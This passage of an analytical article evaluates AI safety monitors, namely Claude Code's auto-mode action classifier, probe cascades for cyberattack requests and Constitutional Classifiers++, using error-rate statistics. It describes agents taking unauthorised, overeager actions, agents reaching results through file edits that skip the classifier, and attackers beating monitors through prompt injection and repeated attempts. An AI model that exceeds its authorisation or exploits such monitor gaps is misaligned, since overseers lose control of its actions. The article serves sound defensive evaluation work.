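The rule set can fail as a first stage when the type of attack changes. It gave a score of zero to 80% of login-bypass attacks, as it did to most harmless traffic, and the cascade escalated only 29% of these attacks. Running Jev on ten million requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year, so forwarding only a fifth of them saves at most about $74,000. A company that could lose far more than that in one break-in might decide to pay to run Jev on every request.

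### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode checks an agent's actions with one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If it says yes, the second stage reads the same input again and reasons before deciding. An action is blocked only if both stages flag it. File reads and edits inside the user's project skip the classifier altogether. Anthropic published these error rates in its engineering post of March 2026:

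| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also about 11% of its correct flags. Both stages use the same model and nearly the same prompt, so the second stage's reasoning evidently makes a difference. The reasoning may also cause some of the misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not asked the agent to overwrite the project's history.

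Neither version dominates the other. The miss weight at which they cost the same is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{0.085-0.004}{0.17-0.066}=0.78$$

At 0.1% prevalence, the break-even point is therefore where a miss is about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. Using both stages is best if a miss is between 5 and 780 times as bad. Above 780, the first stage alone is better, and below 5, running no classifier is better. For the synthetic data thefts, the second stage adds fewer misses, so the first stage alone is better only above about 2,100.

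The break-even ratio of 780 depends on about five extra misses among 52 actions. One more miss would lower it to about 660, and one fewer would raise it to about 960. The published 6.6% isn't a whole number of actions out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs. Prevalence affects the ratio even more. If one action in 10,000 oversteps instead of one in 1,000, the ratio is 7,800.

The second stage removes false alarms but adds misses. Anthropic argues that false alarms in auto mode are bearable because each usually leads to a single retry, but this weakens the case for accepting more misses to remove them. Many users would put up with 780 retries to save a production database. The rule that halts the agent after twenty blocks provides a better argument for the second stage, because a false alarm that stops a long job while its owner is asleep is much worse than a retry. A harmless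 session would reach that limit after about 235 checked actions with the first stage alone, compared with about 5,000 with both stages.

Anthropic doesn't report how the second stage would do on its own. The pair can block only what both stages flag, so if the second stage's verdicts stayed the same, it would have a miss rate of at most 17% on its own and would block at least 0.4% of harmless actions. If its actual rates are close to those limits, the first stage improves neither error rate and only saves computing.

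### Computing cost as a third quantity

Detector C dominated detector B on error rates. But if C needed ten times as much computing, a developer paying for it would have to weigh C's better error rates against the extra cost before choosing it. Dominance is rarer when a detector must also be at least as good on computing cost.

The expected cost needs only one more term. If checking one item costs k on average, the quantity to minimise becomes

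$$f+\lambda m+\frac{k}{(1-\pi)\,c_F}$$

If each check counts as a thousandth of a false alarm, checking every request adds 1,000 units per million requests, about as much as all of A's false alarms.

For a cascade in which both stages must flag, k is the cost of the first stage plus a share s of the cost of the second. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) gives the formula for s:

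$$s=\pi\times\text{first catch rate}+(1-\pi)\times\text{first false positive rate}$$

In its test, 8% of the images showed a defect. The first stage sent on 53% of all images, including 49% of the faultless ones, so 85% of the images it sent on were false alarms. When harm is rarer, the false positive rate determines s almost completely. At 0.1% prevalence, auto mode's second stage would run on 8.6% of the checked actions, nearly all of them harmless.

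This also makes savings measured on a balanced test set misleading. Zhang and colleagues report that their confirming cascade uses 2.2 times less compute than running the second check on every request, because the first stage sent only 46% of the test items to the second. With the same error rates at 0.1% prevalence, it would send about 2.7%, and the cascade would use about 35 times less compute, including the small amount used by the probe.

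### A probe in front of Gemini Flash

Kramár and colleagues built a two-threshold cascade to detect cyberattack requests. Their selected probe classifies prompts with very low or very high scores, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies those in between. The probe reuses calculations that the protected model makes anyway, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as classifying a prompt with a language model.

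The search for good thresholds starts with Flash judging every prompt. It then moves prompts to the probe, working inwards from both ends of the probe's score range, and records how each move changes the weighted error. Choosing the moves that add the least error per saved call to Flash gives the best available trade-off. Some moves lower the error, because the probe is right about certain prompts that Flash gets wrong. On the test data, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the inference cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse.

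If the measured errors are right, the cascade has a lower weighted error than Flash and uses less computing. But the error bars are wide and overlap at most points on the curve. Kramár and colleagues also chose the best points using the test data, which favours the cascade, though they consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter. Their formula for the cascade's error bars averages the errors of the probe and Flash as if the prompts sent to Flash were a random sample, but the cascade works only because those prompts are not chosen at random.

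The paper is also unclear about how many prompts reach Flash. For the point with the lowest error, it gives the share as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If all prompts were equally long, a fiftieth of the cost would mean that about 2% reach Flash, so the cost figure may describe a cheaper point on the curve.

These results also do not establish dominance on all three quantities. The paper claims that the cascade has a lower miss rate than the language model alone, but the graph it cites plots only the weighted error. With weights of 5:2:50, that error could easily fall because of fewer false alarms, even if the miss rate did not.

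### The cascades in Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues report all three quantities for four systems. The number of serious weaknesses that hired attackers found serves as a proxy for the miss rate. The "exchange classifier" is the single detector that reads each answer together with its prompt. In the two-stage cascade, a model that uses about a third as much compute as the second stage reads everything and passes about 10% to the second stage. The production system replaces that first model with a probe, which passes on about 5.5%.

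| System | Computing (previous system = 100) | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system, rebuilt | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The previous system's refusal rate of 0.38%, mentioned earlier, is for the version that Anthropic first published. The version rebuilt for this comparison had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The production system still beats the rebuilt version in every column, but its lead on refusals is much smaller than the 0.38% figure suggests.

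On these figures, the cascade dominates the exchange classifier, but only the saving in computing is large enough to rely on. The attackers found five weaknesses in 569,000 attempts on the cascade and two in 226,000 on the exchange classifier. The cascade's rate is slightly lower, but one more weakness would have made it higher. The attackers also found weaknesses in the cascade faster, after 33 hours on average. The researchers replaced half of the target questions and raised the rewards between the two tests, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

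Staging accounts for only part of the saving. The cascade needs 5.4 times less computing than the exchange classifier, but its newer second-stage model alone would have needed 3 times less, so adding a first stage saves a factor of about 1.8. A first stage that needs a third as much computing as the second can never save more than a factor of three, even if it passes nothing to the second. A probe needs almost no computing, which removes this limit and explains most of the further eightfold saving in the production system.

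The production system averages the two stages' scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the external classifier, instead of requiring both to flag. A very high probe score can therefore outweigh a slightly low classifier score. If the two stages' errors were independent, the ideal combined score would be the sum of their log-likelihood ratios, and a weighted average is a practical approximation to it.

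Averaging helps most when the detectors make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded attack conversations, the probe's scores agreed less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. Pairing the probe with the better external classifier let through clearly fewer attacks than either did alone, while pairing the two external classifiers helped only modestly. The researchers chose the weights using the same conversations they tested on, but equal weights did almost as well.

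The production system does not dominate the cascade, because it refuses more traffic (0.050% compared with 0.036%). Attackers found one weakness in it in 198,000 attempts, which is a better result than the cascade's but weak evidence that it is more robust. If the two systems were equally robust, attackers would still have found at most one weakness about half the time. The refusal rates were measured in different periods and on different Claude models, so part of the difference in refusal rates may come from the traffic.

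If the two systems are equally robust and the gap in refusals is real, the production system refuses 140 more requests per million in return for a smaller computing bill. As first published, the previous system added 23% to the cost of running the model it protected. If the same holds for the rebuilt version, the cascade adds about 6.4% and the production system 0.8%. The production system therefore saves the cost of serving about 400 requests for each extra refusal. Most companies would probably accept that exchange for ordinary chats. They might hesitate if the extra refusals fell mainly on scientists, and according to the paper, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

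## How far a measured ranking can be trusted

Several of the comparisons so far depended on only a few errors. One more weakness would have reversed the order of Anthropic's cascade and its exchange classifier, and about five extra misses among 52 actions determined when auto mode's second stage was worth running. A larger test would settle such cases, but it can still mislead a developer if its requests, labels or the number of attempts it allows differ from real use.

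### Small counts

If a detector makes k errors on n items, its measured error rate is p = k/n, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of p. For small k this can put the lower limit below zero, and for k = 0 it has no width at all. The Wilson interval avoids both problems:

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

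The counts in the next table follow from published percentages.

| Result | Errors | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, harmless actions blocked | 40 of 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.29% to 0.54% |
| Auto mode, overeager actions missed | 9 of 52 | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, false alarms on long coding requests | 6 of 812 | 0.74% | 0.34% to 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, same requests | 2 of 812 | 0.25% | 0.07% to 0.89% |

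If a detector makes no errors in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true error rate is about 3/n. This "rule of three" holds because a detector with error rate p makes no errors with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A detector that makes no errors in 720 trials could therefore still have an error rate of 0.42%.

Anthropic commissioned a test of that size from Trajectory Labs. The test used planted instructions to try to hijack three Claude models running auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If a scenario always ends the same way, there are only 72 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 4%. The test also provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models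 without it. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, and a test with the same underlying success rate would produce no successes about one time in seven.

A small difference between two large samples can be just as uncertain. On 33,132 short coding requests, Kramár and colleagues measured false positive rates of 0.25% for Flash and 0.20% for Pro, or about 83 and 66 false alarms. If these came from separate samples, the difference of 17 would have a 95% interval from −7 to 41. On short attack requests, Flash missed 8.6% and Pro 16.0%. With those miss rates and a prevalence of 0.1%, the break-even ratio is about 7, but the uncertainty in false alarms alone gives it a range from below zero to about 17. A ratio below zero would mean that Flash has lower rates of both errors than Pro on these two sets.

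Pro also raised fewer false alarms on the other three harmless sets, so its advantage there is probably real. A developer who thinks a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms should still choose Flash anywhere in that range. The uncertainty matters more for the study's weighted total, which put Flash ahead by 2.04% to 2.21%. Half of the total's most heavily weighted part comes from the 812 long coding requests in the table, and four more false alarms from Flash on those requests would have put Pro ahead.

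The error bars in that study also measure different kinds of uncertainty for different detectors. Flash's reflect the limited number of test items, while the probes' reflect chance variation in training, because the researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the run with the lowest validation error. They estimated that if they repeated this procedure, their selected probe would beat the AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time. If they had instead picked the selected probe's training run by its test error, that error would have fallen from 2.6% to about 2.2%, level with Pro's, though part of that gain would have been due to chance on the test items.

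### Two verdicts on the same items

When two detectors judge the same items, the items on which they agree can't show which is better. *McNemar's test* therefore uses only the disagreements. If the first detector alone is right on b items and the second alone on c, and neither is better overall, each disagreement is like a coin flip. The statistic

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

then exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

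Anthropic's August 2026 announcement about auto mode includes a study that suits this test. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Auto mode judged the same commands, none of which ever ran.

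| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 937 commands (89%) and the testers 143 (13.6%). The 247 commands on which they agreed drop out, leaving 800 against 6:

$$\frac{(800-6)^2}{806}\approx 782$$

The catch rates differ by 75.4 percentage points (95% interval about 73 to 78), far too much to be explained by chance.

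Any test would have detected a gap this wide. Pairing matters more for close results, such as Flash's 83 false alarms and Pro's 66. If the two models never flagged the same harmless request, they disagreed on 149 requests and the statistic is 1.9, which is compatible with chance. If they shared at least 37 false alarms, they disagreed on 75 or fewer requests and the statistic passes the 3.84 threshold. The error rates are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the number of shared errors to tell the cases apart.

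The testers' result has limits that McNemar's test can't detect. They worked in an environment set up for the study, and someone guarding their own code might read prompts more carefully. But real users approve 97% of permission prompts, and the testers' attention faded in a way that seems realistic, as they blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The announcement also doesn't give the number of different commands in the study. If there were only ten or so, auto mode's 89% describes its performance only on those commands.

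A larger gap is that every command in the study was dangerous. A rule that blocks everything would have caught all 1,053 and beaten auto mode by 116 to 0 in McNemar's test. To show that auto mode dominates human review, Anthropic would also need evidence that it raises no more false alarms, but the study reports no false-alarm rates for either.

Users reject 3% of permission prompts, and since few prompts are dangerous, most of those rejections presumably stop harmless actions. Auto mode's earlier false positive rate was 0.4%. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that auto mode makes fewer errors of both kinds than users do, but users also reject prompts when they want the work done differently, and the 0.4% comes from an older version and a different mix of actions. Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, reports that about 10% of its sessions include a block. Anthropic presents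 this as a sign that auto mode works without slowing legitimate tasks, but a 0.4% false positive rate would by itself cause a block in about 10% of sessions if each session had 26 harmless checked actions.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This supports the study, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, perhaps because they run longer, serious harm would be slightly more common per session under auto mode. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

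### When the test data change

A confidence interval for an error rate applies only to items of the same kind as those tested. On a different kind of item, the error rate can fall far outside the interval. Kramár and colleagues tested an attention probe trained on short prompts, which missed 10% of short attack requests. At the same threshold, it missed 88% of attack requests placed among long codebases. A version also trained on long prompts missed 1.3% of those requests.

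Test items can also be too similar to the training data. Kramár and colleagues found that 1,711 of their 2,147 long attack prompts contained requests that also appeared in the short training data, and they removed those prompts before testing. Keeping them would have given a larger sample and a narrower interval, but the estimate would have been less relevant to performance on new requests.

*Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026), a paper on security checks for AI agents, gives two examples of false positive rates that depend on the test. One filter raised no false alarms on 10,000 items generated from templates, so the Wilson interval for its false positive rate has an upper limit of 0.038%. The paper notes that this result covers only the kind of data the filter was designed for. A fuller version of the system also watched for unusual behaviour, such as more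 than 60 requests a minute from one user. Its false positive rate was high because the test program sent about 250 requests a second, which is faster than any user, so the rate doesn't measure how often the system would wrongly flag real users.

### The independent stress test of auto mode

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, reported a miss rate of 81.0% for auto mode (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%), far above Anthropic's 17%. They wrote 128 requests for four routine jobs: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open which objects it covered, how many it affected or how risky the environment was. A Claude agent carried out the requests in auto mode, and the researchers used a reference answer about what the user had authorised to check 253 actions that changed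 something.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the counts, which together with the published rates imply this breakdown.

| | Unauthorised | Authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 27 | 22 |
| Checked and allowed | 64 | 47 |
| Allowed without a check | 51 | 42 |

The miss rate is 115/142, or 81.0%, and the false positive rate is 22/111, or 19.8%. The bottom row contains file edits inside the user's project, which skip the classifier. When the expected command wasn't available, the agent often got the same result by editing a file. An unwanted edit is still a miss for the user, because the change happens whether or not a classifier checked it. But these edits explain only part of the gap. Among the 160 actions that the classifier checked, the miss rate was still 70.3%, and the false positive rate was 31.9%.

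The classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions and 32% of the authorised ones. Its miss rate (70%) and false-positive rate (32%) add up to 102%, when a detector that flags at random would average 100%. On this test, a block was therefore no evidence that the action was unauthorised.

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from 17% to a fundamentally different workload and don't regard the two figures as contradictory. Anthropic's 52 actions were cases from real use in which an agent had clearly overstepped. The stress test was designed to put permitted and forbidden objects side by side, so that similar commands could be right or wrong depending on which object they touched. Neither figure is an estimate for ordinary work. A developer whose agents often clean up shared resources on vague instructions should expect a figure closer to the stress test's.

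### Disputed labels

The two figures are also based on different definitions of what auto mode should block. According to Anthropic, the classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Ji and colleagues asked whether the user had authorised each action. An agent that deletes one wrong item from a list in the user's own project has made an error by Ji and colleagues' standard, but perhaps not by Anthropic's.

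The errors fit this explanation. Machine Heart reports that the miss rate was 94.4% when a request concerned a single object and 77.6% when it concerned everything under a work ticket. The false positive rate was 9.2% in low-risk environments and 34.8% in high-risk ones. Auto mode seems to have responded to how dangerous an action looked, and much less to whether the user had permitted it. Some of the false alarms may be welcome, because Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and someone who follows that advice might want auto mode to stop an authorised action there. The misses are harder to excuse, since few users want an agent to cancel somebody else's job.

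The labels may contain errors too. Machine Heart reports that Claude Opus judged the actions and people verified its judgments. A judge from the same model family as the classifier might make the same mistakes, which would make auto mode look better than it is.

Even a few doubtful labels can distort a low error rate. If a share e of the items labelled harmless are in fact harmful, the measured false positive rate is

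$$(1-e)f+e(1-m)$$

With e = 1%, detector A's false positive rate appears to be 0.8% when it is really 0.1%, and detector B's appears to be 1.9% when it is really 1%. B therefore seems to raise 2.4 times as many false alarms as A, when it really raises ten times as many. Similarly, if a developer would allow a tenth of the items labelled harmful, B's miss rate appears to be 14% when it is really 5%.

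A label error rate of 1% is optimistic. When Hu had two language models relabel 150 items, they agreed at a kappa of 0.92, which on balanced data means they disagreed on about 4% of items. Only the items on which the two detectors disagree can affect which one ranks higher, so experts could review just those, which is less expensive than checking every label by hand. The experts shouldn't know which detector flagged which item.

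The testing method can also change which actions are authorised. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, tested whether auto mode would allow particular actions. It put the instructions to take those actions in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. When the same instructions were in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every action, presumably because a user who asks for something has authorised it.

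In the same study, auto mode was scored on fewer items than its rivals because the agent never took some of the proposed actions. This could distort the ranking. Suppose an agent refuses the 40 most obviously harmful of 100 actions, and auto mode blocks 40 of the remaining 60, so it misses 33%. A rival scored on all 100 misses 25%. If auto mode would also have blocked the 40 obvious ones, it would miss 20% of the full set, fewer than the rival.

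The same product name can refer to different detectors. Anthropic's first error rates for Claude Code's auto mode were for a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which compares ways of approving coding agents' actions, ran auto mode with gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier model. A table that listed detectors by product would put both sets of results under the same name. In the 2026 test, file edits that Claude Code already allows inside the working folder still skipped the classifier.

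### What Apollo's test leaves open

Apollo Research tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks that Apollo shared with Anthropic and a second set that Anthropic never saw.

The unseen attacks are the fairer test, because Anthropic could tune the classifier to the shared ones. On the unseen set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of this set, the new version would newly catch about 60 of every 1,000 attacks and newly miss about 18, for a miss rate of about 7.8%. So the improvement seems to extend to new attacks. Whether it is larger than chance would produce depends on the number of attacks, which Anthropic doesn't give. McNemar's statistic would be about 23 with 1,000 attacks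 and about 2 with 100.

The unreported false positive rate could have risen or fallen. Anthropic added context, including whether a repository is public and whether the user has unsaved changes. With this context, the classifier could allow a harmless upload to a private repository that it would previously have blocked. But Anthropic also added rules about handling data, which could make the classifier block ordinary work more often.

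A developer can still work out how large an increase in false positives would be acceptable. Suppose the false positive rate doubled from 0.4% to 0.8% in return for the 5-point fall in misses. The break-even miss weight would be 0.004/0.05 = 0.08, so at 0.1% prevalence the new version would be better if a miss were more than 80 times as bad as a false alarm. This assumes that misses would also fall by 5 points on real misbehaviour. Anthropic warns that the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and that the 7% shouldn't be read as the miss rate on real traffic.

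### Repeated attempts

Most tests score each item once. If people can retry, and a detector misses each attempt independently with probability m, its miss rate over k attempts is

$$1-(1-m)^k$$

| Detector | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 66% | 99.9% |
| B | 5% | 14% | 64% |

Over twenty attempts, B's miss rate rises from 5% to 64%, and A hardly stops anyone.

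Independent verdicts are the worst case for a given average. If B always gives the same request the same verdict, the rate stays at 5%. Real detectors fall between these two cases, so a fair estimate needs a separate success rate for each request, measured over several attempts. Kramár and colleagues did this for 100 requests, with 20 runs each. They found that an automated attacker that learned from earlier failures did no better than one that repeated the first step.

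The consequences of a flag matter as much as the miss rate. If attempts are independent, an attacker triggers 19 flags on average before getting past B, but only about two before getting past A. If the company suspends an account at its third flag, the three-attempt column applies, and B stops 86% of attackers. If flags have no consequences, the last column is more accurate.

Agents also retry, and auto mode stops them only after three blocks in a row. Anthropic says the route an agent tries after a block is usually safer. If each new attempt were just as harmful as the first, and the classifier missed 17% of such actions independently, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time.

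### What a fair comparison has to report

- The number of errors and the number of items behind every rate, separately for harmful and harmless items, with intervals. "17%" and "9 of 52" invite very different levels of trust.
- Both error rates for every detector, measured on the same items at stated thresholds, together with how many items each detector alone got right.
- Where the items came from, how closely they resemble real traffic, whether any overlap with training data, and how common harm is in the traffic the detector will actually face.
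- The policy that decided which items count as harmful, who applied it, how often they disagreed, and whether the ranking survives without the disputed items.
- What counts as one item, and what happened to items that skipped the detector or never reached it. The end-to-end rate and the rate on checked items should both appear, as they do in Ji and colleagues' stress test.
- The exact version tested, including the model behind it, its instructions and its settings.
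- How the developer chose the threshold and the version, and on which data. Results on the data used for that choice don't count as a test.
- How many attempts the test allowed, whether they were independent, and what a flag would have led to in the real product.
- After any update, both error rates for the old and new versions on the same items, including harmless ones.
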